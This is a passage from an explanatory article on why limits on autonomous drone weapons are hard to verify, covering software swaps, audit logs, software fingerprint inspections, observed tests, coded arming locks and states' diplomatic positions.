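3. The camera, computer and explosive stay the same, so neither a satellite photograph of the factory nor an inspector with a screwdriver would reveal the change.
4. An army can load the new program onto thousands of drones shortly before an attack and restore the old one afterwards.
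5. The explosion often destroys the computer. To anyone on the ground, a drone that waited for approval looks just like one that didn't.

Public information often can't show how far a person was involved in an attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). This is why the argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya is still unsettled. The readable code in Zaporizhzhia was an exception, and the Russians can easily encrypt such code in future.

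In den Bosch's definition counts a weapon as autonomous because of what it can do, so an inspector doesn't have to find out who approved a particular attack. But the effect of the definition depends on whether "can" includes what a drone could do after a software update. If it does, a great many guided drones count as autonomous weapons, and armies at war will refuse the limits. Otherwise, a state can keep the autonomous software on a memory card and declare that it has no autonomous weapons.

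### Logs, tests and locks

The REAIM document recommends audit trails, incident reports and digital forensics. A drone could record when its software found a target, whether a person approved it and when it attacked. Engineers can link the entries mathematically so that later changes can be detected, but this doesn't stop a program from recording an approval that nobody gave. The record also has to survive the explosion or be sent out by radio, which is impossible if the enemy is jamming the signal. The army keeps the log, and under the draft two-tier text, its own state would investigate incidents through internal mechanisms.

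Inspectors could check that drones run approved software without reading the code. A state would deposit a digital fingerprint of its approved program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program, and inspectors would compare it with the fingerprints of drones they picked at random. If 5% of the drones ran a different program, a check of 60 would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But with a day's warning, the army could reload the approved version on every drone, and the inspectors would find nothing. A fingerprint also doesn't show what the approved program does. Someone would have to examine the code to learn that, and Turkey said on the record in September that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, which confirms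 other diplomats' accounts of its opposition.

Foreign observers could instead watch a test in which the army jams the drone's link, and see whether the drone waits or attacks. They would learn only how that drone behaved that day. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over, and a weapon's software could also recognise a test and change the weapon's behaviour. Governments haven't agreed even to observed tests. The REAIM document only suggests exploring visits to facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security", and the two-tier draft encourages a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews.

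A physical lock might work better than a record. Some nuclear weapons won't arm without a code, and a drone's explosive could also require a coded signal from its operator. Inspectors could examine the circuit, and an army that wanted to cheat would have to rebuild each drone by hand instead of updating its software, which would be slower and harder to hide. But jamming the signal would make the drone harmless, so the armies that most need watching are the least likely to install the lock.

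Since none of these methods would reliably catch a determined cheat, agreements will probably last longest where states gain little by cheating. An army has a reason of its own to keep a drone inside a set area, because a stray one may hit its own side. It has much less reason to keep requiring a person to approve attacks on moving trucks behind the front, where jamming makes approval hardest to get and outsiders are least able to tell whether anyone gave it.
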